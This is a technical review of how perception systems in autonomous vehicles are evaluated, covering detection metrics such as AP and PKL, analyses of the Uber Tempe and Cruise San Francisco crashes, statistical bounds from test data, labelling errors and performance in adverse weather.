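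Testers must decide when a reported box matches a real one. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from above, a pedestrian might fit a box 0.6 metres square. If the detector places that box 0.2 metres to one side, the IoU is 0.5. The same shift along the length of a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres gives an IoU of 0.91. With a threshold of 0.7, the car counts as detected, while the pedestrian counts as both a missed detection and a false detection, even though any well-designed planner would brake for the misplaced box. The benchmark for nuScenes, a widely used dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, avoids this problem by matching objects by the distance between their centres.

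Precision and recall also change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole range of thresholds in one number, which *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) defines in the standard way:

AP = (1/|R|) × Σ ρ(r), summed over the recall levels r in R

R is a set of evenly spaced recall levels, often 40, and ρ(r) is the best precision the detector achieves at recall r or higher. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes and, in nuScenes, over several matching distances.

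Two detectors can have the same AP even if one is much more dangerous than the other. A test might have 100 pedestrians: 10 in the car's lane at 15 metres, 80 at 30 metres and 10 on a distant pavement at 60 metres. Detector A misses only the 10 on the distant pavement, detector B misses only the 10 in the lane, and neither makes any false detections. Both have a precision of 1 at the first 36 of the 40 recall levels and 0 at the last four. Both therefore have an AP of 0.90, although a car relying on detector B would drive into the people in its lane.

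AP can also hide a badly chosen threshold, because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A detector that gives every pedestrian a score of 0.25 and every phantom 0.10 has a perfect AP, but if the car's software discards everything below 0.3, the car will never react to a pedestrian.

*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a combined safety measure for object and lane detection, found this kind of mismatch in its tests. The safety and performance scores agreed in most scenarios, but in some cases the detector missed highly critical objects even though the ordinary performance scores averaged over 0.95. A high AP is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a detector than a poor AP is to distrust it.

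### Weighting errors by danger

The simplest correction gives nearby objects more weight. Distance-weighted recall divides the summed weights of the detected objects by the summed weights of all objects, where each object's weight is 1/distance. In the example above, detector A scores 0.95 and detector B 0.81. The metric now correctly ranks A above B, but 0.81 still seems high for a detector that misses everyone directly in front of the car, because the 80 pedestrians at 30 metres make up most of the total weight. To show how well a detector finds the ten pedestrians in the lane, testers have to report recall for them separately.

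Weighting by time replaces distance with the time until the car would reach the object. A pedestrian 28 metres ahead is two seconds away at 50 km/h and five seconds away at 20 km/h, so the same miss counts for more in the faster car. Time reflects the real danger better than distance does, but the score then depends on a prediction of which objects will be in the car's path.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines zones around the car in which a collision is possible, using the safe-distance formulas from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Its metric penalises undetected objects inside those zones and accounts for how long detection takes. According to the paper, a good score does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, because the score covers only object perception.

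Measuring perception errors by braking effort gives the result a physical unit. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes two measures, the total braking demand associated with false detections and the peak demand associated with missed ones. On the same principle, stopping for the pedestrian first reported at 28 metres requires braking at 4.6 m/s² after the half-second delay, which is possible if the car can brake at up to 6 m/s² but not if its limit is 4 m/s². An engineer can compare that number directly with the grip of a wet road, unlike an AP of 0.90. The paper leaves three additions to future work: using a map to filter out irrelevant objects, checking the scores against closed-loop or manual judgements, and plotting braking effort against recall as the confidence threshold changes.

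### Measuring errors by their effect on a planner

Another approach avoids hand-chosen weights by running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and comparing the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) introduced the best-known version, the planning KL divergence (PKL), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds, given a map and the objects detected in the previous two seconds. For each future moment, the network assigns a probability to every square of a grid, each 0.3 metres wide.

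The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities Q departs from another set P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all grid cells x

The PKL of a detector A is the sum of these divergences over the future moments t + Δ:

PKL(A) = Σ D( p(x at t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t + Δ | objects reported by A) )

A perfect detector has a PKL of zero. A simplified grid with two outcomes, "stop" and "continue", shows how the measure separates errors. With the true objects, the planner gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane, the planner gives 0.05 and 0.95, and the divergence is 2.4. If it misses a parked car behind the vehicle instead, the planner gives 0.89 and 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.0005. AP would count each error as one missed object.

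In scenes where PKL and the standard scores disagreed, human judges agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) then applied PKL to all submissions to the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL was only "somewhat correlated" with mAP, and the two metrics responded differently to traffic density, speed, bends and junctions.

PKL's weakness as a safety measure is that it measures changes in the plan rather than danger. If the planner would ignore a pedestrian on an unlit road even when the object list includes them, missing that pedestrian does not change the plan, so the detector's score does not suffer. An error that makes the car too cautious can also score as badly as one that makes it reckless. The derivation assumes that other road users do not react during the four seconds. The planner is also rough, with its most probable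 position on average 1.27 metres from where the human driver went. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) accepts that all such measures depend on the planner, and concludes that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. A manufacturer could therefore use PKL to choose between two of its own detectors, but an authority could not use it to compare two manufacturers' figures.

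### Whether better scores lead to better driving

The baseline study for this question is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving software, ran each on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator, and correlated the detectors' scores with their driving results. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

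AP correlated at 0.81 with an overall driving score and at 0.90 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score, which averages mAP with measures of error in position, size, heading and speed, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.91. A planner-based measure, the average difference between two planned paths, had weaker correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. AP weighted by inverse distance was the best predictor of collisions, at 0.955, but it predicted the overall driving score less well than plain AP because it gave higher scores to cautious cars that completed less of their routes.

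These results support using dataset scores for rough comparisons, especially since the scores take minutes to compute and the simulated drives take three days per detector. But eight of the 16 detectors were versions of the other eight with 36 hours of training instead of 72, which probably widened the range of quality and made high correlations easier to obtain. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner and warned that another might rely on different features of the detections.

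In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner, with three published camera detectors. They used each detector in its released form and in a form corrected for the cameras of a new car. The planners drove in closed loop for 16 seconds at a time through scenes reconstructed from real city streets. A run succeeded if it had no at-fault collision, off-road driving, rule violation or unjustified stop.

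| Detections given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | PDM-Closed: success / collisions | Diffusion Planner: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | 89.7% / 6.9% | 56.8% / 29.5% |
| Detector 1, released | 0.029 | 71.4% / 25.8% | 48.0% / 38.3% |
| Detector 1, corrected | 0.450 | 79.9% / 15.2% | 60.7% / 25.8% |
| Detector 2, released | 0.346 | 79.9% / 17.0% | 56.1% / 31.0% |
| Detector 2, corrected | 0.446 | 80.5% / 15.2% | 58.0% / 27.3% |
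| Detector 3, released | 0.204 | 76.3% / 19.9% | 59.4% / 26.9% |
| Detector 3, corrected | 0.405 | 82.4% / 12.7% | 58.9% / 27.2% |

With the PDM-Closed planner, each correction reduced collisions. With Diffusion Planner, doubling the mAP of detector 3 made no real difference, and four of the six detector versions led to more successful runs than the ground truth did. When the worst detector is excluded, the correlation between mAP and success across the other five is about 0.8 for PDM-Closed and 0.1 for Diffusion Planner. Five points are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference fits Zhu and colleagues' explanation that Diffusion Planner's own weaknesses limit its success.

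The detector at the top of the table was close to useless, with an mAP of 0.029, yet PDM-Closed still completed 71 per cent of the runs with it, presumably because many runs contained nothing that the car had to avoid. A success rate averaged over ordinary traffic is therefore an insensitive test of perception. The mAP in this experiment covers only vehicles, so the results do not show how pedestrian detection affects driving.

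*Check Your Blind Spots* chose routes that require braking for vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, and recorded missed braking and unnecessary hard braking as well as collisions. Even so, preventable collisions occurred in only 2 to 8 of the 465 runs for each way of running the detector. These counts are too small to rank the methods reliably, and the paper claims only to describe braking behaviour, not driving safety.

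### Tempe, March 2018

Two crashes show how these categories apply outside the laboratory. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h under ADS control, with a human operator on board to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software registered.

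| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
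| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman early enough, when the car was roughly 108 metres away. The car needed about 52 metres to stop, allowing for a half-second delay and its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. But the software repeatedly misclassified her, and it discarded her tracking history each time the class changed. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane, while she steadily crossed the road.

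Discarding her history was a design decision. A tracker that kept her past positions could have extrapolated her path whether it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A benchmark that matched objects by position alone would have counted many of these frames as correct detections. One that scored each class separately would have counted a missed pedestrian and a false vehicle or bicycle. Neither benchmark would have measured the loss of her history.

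Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could have reduced the severity of the crash. But Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because its developers worried about false alarms. If maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard. Suppressing braking to guard against false alarms thus made the consequences of a misclassification worse.

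Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was engaged. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement and assuming ideal sensor operation. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at below 16 km/h in the other three. The operator was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

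The perception system was therefore at fault for the unstable classes, but that error would not have led to a death without several other decisions. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The claim is plausible because the revised software keeps an object's history when its class changes. But Uber produced this result itself, on a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

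### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash that led California to suspend the company's driverless permits had two phases, and perception played a different part in each. On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash, and Cruise (2024) later released its report. Koopman (2024), who also examined the crash, points out that Cruise commissioned the investigation and that its technical part is redacted, so outsiders cannot check all of its reasoning.

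The Cruise car tracked the pedestrian continuously until shortly after the Nissan hit her. Classification and tracking then became intermittent, and the last correct classification came about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and slowed only from 30.7 to 29.9 km/h. She had landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before contact, which was also the latest moment the car could have sent a braking command in time to avoid her. Faster perception could have softened the first impact but probably not prevented it. Exponent lists the car's failure to predict that she might enter its lane as a different contributing factor. The software had checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

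The second phase was avoidable. The car's collision detection used the last tracking data to locate the impact. Just before contact, only the woman's raised leg was visible to the relevant lidar sensors, and the recorded track did not match her real position. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but it tried to pull over instead. It halted briefly, set off again, reached 12 km/h and dragged her for about six metres.

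The critical error was a position error that followed a lost track. According to Exponent, misclassification played no part in this phase because, after a collision, the software treated all objects other than vehicles as it would a pedestrian. The map also had a mislabelled lane edge, which made the software look for another place to stop even though the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop.

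The perception error was more to blame here than in Tempe, because the car would have made an emergency stop if it had located the pedestrian accurately. Even so, the error was dangerous only because the design let the car move off after hitting someone without first establishing where she was. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

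### When there is no list of objects

Investigators could reconstruct both crashes because the software had recorded classes, positions and tracks. An end-to-end model may record only the sensor data and the planned path, and investigators can't tell from a bad path alone which of the six types of error occurred, if any.

Testers can instead score the planned path on recorded drives, but how well that score predicts closed-loop driving depends heavily on the metric. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published end-to-end models in open-loop tests, which use recorded drives, and in closed-loop tests. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant relationship with closed-loop performance (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of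 0.90 across eight models, although some models still ranked differently in the two kinds of test.

Collision checks on recorded data can mislead. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of an end-to-end model and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. It suggests this happens because the open-loop check assumes other road users will not react to the car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reasonably argues that recorded images or point clouds can support a comparison of perception, but that a claim about closed-loop driving also needs evidence of how commands, motion and later observations affect one another.

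Testers can also check whether the model brakes when it should, but they must then check for unnecessary braking too, as *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows. On recordings from a real vehicle, further training raised one model's braking response from 0 to 0.64 in one version and 0.44 in another, but its unnecessary braking rate stayed at 1.0. Because the model also braked when there was no hazard, its higher braking response does not show that it perceives hazards.

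Some end-to-end models also produce auxiliary outputs, such as boxes and predicted paths for other road users, but these only partly replace the missing object list. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict collisions in four such models by comparing the auxiliary outputs with the plan. When a predicted road user overlapped the planned path, the warning was usually right. In the large majority of cases there was no overlap, and the check could not tell which of those plans were risky. Auxiliary outputs are therefore much better evidence of danger when they show a conflict than of safety when they show none.

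Testers can also train a small network, called a probe, to read particular information, such as an object's position, from the model's internal values. Xiong and colleagues used this principle to build a monitor that estimates the risk of collision from both the internal values and the model's auxiliary outputs. In closed-loop simulations of critical situations with the model UniAD, the monitor identified half of the collisions with 95 per cent precision. When the car braked in response to the monitor's warnings, the collision rate fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent.

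The result also shows the limits of probes as evidence about perception. UniAD's outputs and internal values contained enough information to predict many of the collisions its plans caused. A tester who found the pedestrian's position with a probe would know that the information was present, but not whether the planner used it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form the probe cannot read.

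To find out what the plan depends on, testers have to change one input and keep everything else the same. They can remove the pedestrian from the images and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, and a careful driver would have slowed down, the model has failed to respond to the pedestrian, even if its boxes or probes indicate that it detected one. This test cannot show whether the model failed to perceive the pedestrian or failed to act, and it works only if the edited images are realistic enough.

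Zhu and colleagues intervened in this way on an end-to-end planner that they had trained further on human driving. They changed only the input for the car's current acceleration and left the camera images as they were. The planner had been slowing down because that input reflected braking the human driver had already begun, not because of anything in the scene. On recorded drives it would have seemed to respond to hazards, but in a car without a human driver, it would have had no human braking to react to.

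## What performance on a test dataset can establish

Evidence about a perception model usually starts with held-out data, labelled recordings that the engineers kept out of training. If a model misses no pedestrians in 3,000 recorded encounters, its developer would like to conclude that it will hardly ever miss one on the road. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that this can only be an inference, because a perception model has no complete specification to test against.

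Inferring how a model will perform on the road from its test results requires five premises. The recorded encounters must resemble those on the road, and each must be a separate trial. The ground truth must be correct. The developer must not have used the test set to choose or improve the model. The streets, the car and the software must stay much as they were during the test. Even if all five premises hold, a model with a perfect result on 3,000 encounters could still miss some on the road, and a short calculation shows how many misses are compatible with that result.

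### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the model misses the pedestrian in any one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small. For 3,000 encounters, the bound is 0.1 per cent per encounter. A model with a higher miss rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of missing none, so statisticians rule out higher rates "at 95 per cent confidence".

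A city taxi that meets ten pedestrians an hour has 1,000 encounters in 100 hours. If its miss rate were at the bound, it would miss one of those pedestrians. The true rate may be far lower, but this test cannot show whether it is.

| Encounters without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible | Misses this allows at ten encounters an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | One in 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One in 100 hours |
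| 30,000 | 0.01% | One in 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | One in 10,000 hours |

Most misses do not lead to a collision, so these are not crash rates. The 3/n formula applies only if there are no misses. A single miss in 3,000 encounters raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent, and the developer cannot use 3/n by dismissing that miss as a freak case.

### Why 90,000 frames are not 90,000 trials

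If each encounter lasts three seconds and the model runs ten times a second, each encounter produces 30 frames. These frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp, so if the coat is too dark for the model in one frame, it is probably too dark in the next. Putting all 90,000 frames from the 3,000 encounters into the formula gives a bound of 0.003 per cent, thirty times lower than the bound from counting encounters, but this is misleading because the frames are not independent.

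A standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the 90,000 frames are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are still equivalent to only about 5,800. The extra frames add no new people, but they do show how early and how steadily the model detects each person, which helps testers find late detections and lost tracks.

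Encounters can also depend on one another, for example if one car recorded them on the same evening. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses a test set of about 150,000 images from only 150 scenes. For faults that depend on conditions that stay the same throughout a scene, such as the weather or dirt on the lens, this test set provides only 150 trials. A perfect result would then put an upper bound of 2 per cent on the share of affected scenes, rather than the 0.002 per cent calculated by treating each image as a separate trial.

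The usual remedy is to count whole scenes or drives, and to put each one entirely in either the training data or the test data. Mohamed and Huang did this with their real fog images. Without this precaution, a test frame can show the same pedestrian as a training frame recorded a tenth of a second earlier.

### Whether the sample resembles the road

Test data reflect where and when a company sends its recording cars. If 1 per cent of the 3,000 encounters took place at dusk in the rain, there are 30 of them. The same perfect result then supports a miss rate below 0.1 per cent overall, but only below about 10 per cent (3/30) in those conditions. If the company moves the taxi to a city where a tenth of all encounters happen at dusk in the rain, the overall miss rate could be as high as 1 per cent without contradicting the test.

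Recordings of bad weather are scarce. According to *WeatherGen* (2025), which proposes a way to generate artificial lidar data, collecting and preparing even a thousand frames of real lidar data in adverse weather takes years. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a dataset of real fog, has 101 images. If each image contained one independent pedestrian and the model missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 3 per cent. Mohamed and Huang add that streets tend to be emptier in fog, so each foggy image contains fewer road users.

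Developers can record more of the rare conditions, report results for each condition separately, and weight those results by how often the car will encounter each condition. But the weights are estimates, and weighting cannot account for a condition that nobody recorded. Deciding which combinations of conditions to record is a coverage problem.

### How ground truth goes wrong

Annotators make most ground truth by drawing boxes on camera images or fitting three-dimensional boxes to lidar points. To check how complete such labels are, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched samples of the images for anything missing. The original labels of KITTI, a German driving dataset from 2012, lacked 41.5 per cent of the visible objects,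 and those of Cityscapes, another driving dataset, lacked 11.1 per cent.

The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes areas that the dataset's makers had marked "don't care". If we count only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing labels equal 2.4 per cent of the number of original labels in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes. The experts found that the new labels also missed 11.6 per cent of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8 per cent in Cityscapes.

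These gaps can greatly change a model's score. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original KITTI labels, had an average precision (AP) of 78.5 out of 100 on those labels and 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that model rankings stay largely stable, which is roughly true of the two datasets of everyday photographs but not of KITTI.

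Missing labels weaken a safety claim mainly by hiding missed detections, because testers count misses only among labelled objects. If the annotators of the 3,000 encounters overlooked another 30 faint pedestrians, and the model missed ten of those, the real miss rate would be 0.33 per cent, more than three times the bound, but the model would still have a perfect score. Annotators and models are likely to miss some of the same objects, since both have difficulty with small, partly hidden and crowded ones.

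Wrong labels can also make a model score worse than it should. *AutoVDC* (2025), a paper on automated dataset cleaning, reports 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set, some of them for objects almost completely hidden from the camera. Timing can cause errors in the position of labelled boxes. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a lidar sweep can take a tenth of a second, but each box gives the object's position at a single reference time. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time, so its box can be more than a metre out of place.

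Long range and fog degrade data from both the sensor under test and the sensor used to produce the reference labels. The lidar used for KITTI has scan lines about 0.4 degrees apart and points about 0.17 degrees apart along each line, according to the specifications in *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026). At 100 metres, the gaps are about 70 and 30 centimetres, so a pedestrian returns two or three rows of one or two points each. Fog also weakens and scatters the lidar pulses and washes out the camera image. An annotator may then leave the person out, in which case the test does not penalise a model for missing a pedestrian in conditions where driving is harder.

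Testers can avoid this by staging encounters in which the pedestrian carries a satellite positioning device, or by adding artificial fog to clear images that are already labelled. Mohamed and Huang added fog and kept the original boxes, some of which may contain objects that no camera could see through it. Counting these as misses is right for a safety claim, because the car has to slow down if it can't see far enough, but it does little to show which model is better.

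More annotators per object would also help, but they cost money. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier paper from Penquitt's group, found that cheaper labelling methods can introduce new errors. Gohari (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, replaces annotators with a large general-purpose vision model, which labels bad-weather recordings for training a smaller detector. This is a sensible way to get training data, but if testers made ground truth the same way, the score would measure agreement between two models, and a pedestrian both missed would not count as an error.

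### Test sets that developers use more than once

A test result is weaker evidence of a model's performance if the developer chose the model because of that result. For example, a team might train 14 versions of a model, each with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent but with errors in different encounters. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of getting through the 3,000 encounters without a miss, so there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one will. If the team reports only that version, its perfect result is no evidence that the model is especially good.

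A test provides weaker evidence once engineers have used its results to repair the model. Engineers may notice that the model misses people under umbrellas, add umbrella scenes to the training data and run the same test again. The model has probably improved, but the new score mainly shows whether they fixed the failures they had already found. This problem is especially likely with public benchmarks, because many teams tune their models on the same images for years. General-purpose models trained on images from the internet may even have been trained on benchmark images.

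Benchmark organisers can keep the labels secret and limit the number of submissions. For a release decision, the stronger remedy is a fresh set of recordings that the developer uses only once. This is expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks, because a bound of 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 new encounters for each update.

Setting a confidence threshold on the test data also reuses that data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* studies a separate threshold for each kind of weather, combined with a statistical bound on the expected share of missed objects. Such a bound is useful because it applies to the threshold the car uses, but it holds only if later driving resembles the data used to set that threshold.

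### When the car or the road changes

A test result describes one model, on one set of sensors, at one time. It may no longer hold after new kinds of scooters appear, a city repaints its crossings, or a supplier changes a camera. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, list lenses, image filters and buffering among the things that can differ between the training equipment and the finished car. One of the detectors that Zhu and colleagues tested was close to useless on a new car until they corrected it for that car's cameras.

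The zero-failure bound does not apply here, because it holds only if future encounters come from the same source as the tested ones. Developers therefore limit the claim to particular hardware and software versions, test again after changes, and monitor the cars in use, although monitoring detects some changes only after cars have driven in the new conditions.

### How much weight a test result deserves

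Burton and colleagues, who worked at Bosch and the University of York, developed a framework for deciding how much a piece of performance evidence adds to a safety case. The claim they want to support is a conditional probability:

P(the output meets the safety requirement | the stated assumptions hold) > required level

The assumptions describe the operating conditions, for example that street furniture may partly hide pedestrians. Evidence supports the claim to the extent that reaching a target on the tested sample implies that the inequality holds for all inputs covered by the assumptions. They divide this into four questions:

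- Can the test reveal the faults that would violate the requirement?
- Does the measured quantity correspond to the required performance?
- Does the sample represent the operating conditions?
- Do the results extend to the rest of those conditions, including failures whose causes nobody knows yet?

Test datasets are most useful for the second question. A failure on a realistic image shows a real weakness in the model, provided that the recording equipment matches the car's. Burton and colleagues are more sceptical about the other questions. A test set probably has the same biases as the training data, it may lack rare critical cases even if its proportions are right, and its size limits the performance anyone can claim.

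One of their experiments illustrates the question about faults. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset, and looked for groups of internal values, called feature maps, that respond to the lower half of the body. Ten of these maps were active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases, but in only 5 to 25 per cent when they covered the lower half of the pedestrians in 383 images from Munich. The network had come to depend heavily on legs, which an overall score would not have revealed. They did not measure how many detections were lost as a result, and in one of their examples the network still recognised a woman whose lower half was covered.

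### Pedestrians whom detectors miss more often

A larger, later study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), measured the missed detections themselves, testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians recorded in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet missed 44 per cent of the pedestrians, and its miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. A hidden eye made a difference of only 4 to 5 points. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8 per cent overall, and a hidden left ankle added about 9 points. People with hidden ankles are often behind a parked car that hides more of the body, so the hidden ankle does not account for the whole difference. The difference still matters on the road, because pedestrians often step out from behind parked cars.

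The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, people with straight arms and people with their legs together. The side view is the most worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The ranking of the detectors is less certain. The study combined the dataset's training and validation images, and the developers of the Cascade R-CNN version had trained it on several large datasets beforehand. If those datasets included the same images, its low miss rate is partly due to test-set reuse.

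Khoshkdahan and colleagues summarise earlier studies that compared demographic groups. Detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and had a 1.19 per cent higher miss rate for women than for men. In low light, precision was 2.8 per cent lower for people with darker skin. Another study found stronger differences at night, but it relied on fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset. Small groups limit any test of this kind. If 150 of the 3,000 pedestrians are children and the model detects all of them, the result only puts an upper bound of 2 per cent on the miss rate for children, so a manufacturer could not use it to show that the model detects children as reliably as adults.

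### Results in real rain, snow, fog and darkness

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors only on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested the detectors on ACDC, a dataset of real adverse conditions, and compared the scores with those on clear BDD100K images held out from training. The ranges below cover the five detectors.

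| Condition | Test images | Labelled people | Fall in mAP for cars, buses, trucks and people | Fall in AP for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 238 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 1,826 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 778 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 829 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

Darkness reduced performance the most. YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, found 55 per cent of the labelled people in clear daylight and 36 per cent at night. Fog barely lowered the combined score, but only because better results for buses offset worse results for people, and the fog images contained just 23 buses.

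The night result for trucks is equally uncertain. Each of the three YOLO detectors found five of the 22 trucks (23 per cent), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 43 per cent. Comparing percentage falls in performance can also make a weak detector look better than it is. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather performance, 80 per cent, but its average score in bad conditions was lower than YOLO11m's (0.45 against 0.51).

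The design used by Mahin and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the environment, as they say it does, because the dataset changes together with the weather. ACDC has different streets, cameras and annotators, and these differences may account for part of each drop in performance. A clear-weather test on the same streets and with the same cameras as ACDC would have separated the two effects. The results are good evidence that training only on clear days is inadequate, but they do not show how much performance would drop if the same car drove through the same street in the rain.

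Comparing test results by weather can be misleading. Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on two winter datasets and sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow. Car detection improved as snowfall became heavier. In one dataset, software that removed snowflakes from the data raised AP by an average of 6.7 per cent, so falling snow did make detection harder. But the cars in heavy snow returned more laser points, and the number of points strongly affects whether a detector finds a car. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car bulkier and scatters laser light back more evenly than smooth paint does.

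An earlier study that they cite found falls of up to 50 per cent in heavy snow, but it combined datasets recorded with different lidars. A developer cannot learn from either result how snow affects pedestrian detection, since the winter tests of Yang and Bos cover only cars, and a person rarely carries a thick layer of snow. Weather tests would be fairer if they compared objects of the same size at the same distance. Also matching the objects by number of laser points would hide part of the weather's effect, because losing points is one way that weather impairs detection.

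### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Recordings of real bad weather are scarce and hard to label, so researchers often corrupt clear-weather recordings instead. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes KITTI-C, an early benchmark that applies 27 kinds of corruption to camera and lidar data at five levels of severity. nuScenes-C does the same for nuScenes. Corruption changes one thing at a time and leaves the streets, road users and labels the same, which avoids the main weakness of comparing two datasets. The results help predict performance on the road only if artificial fog affects a model in the same way as real fog.

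Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether artificial corruptions predict real-world performance for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They compared each model's performance under 15 artificial corruptions with its performance on the real images in ACDC. Average performance across all the corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance on ACDC. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 for snow and 0.35 for fog. It was only 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night, which is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

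The paper goes too far in concluding that researchers need not collect such images because artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute. A correlation shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so it can help a developer choose between models. It does not show how much performance a model will lose. Even a perfect correlation could accompany a loss of 5 per cent in artificial rain and 30 per cent in real rain. For fog and darkness, the correlations are too weak even for choosing a model. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) had already reported that artificial blur predicted the effects of real blur well, but that other common corruptions did not correlate with natural ones.

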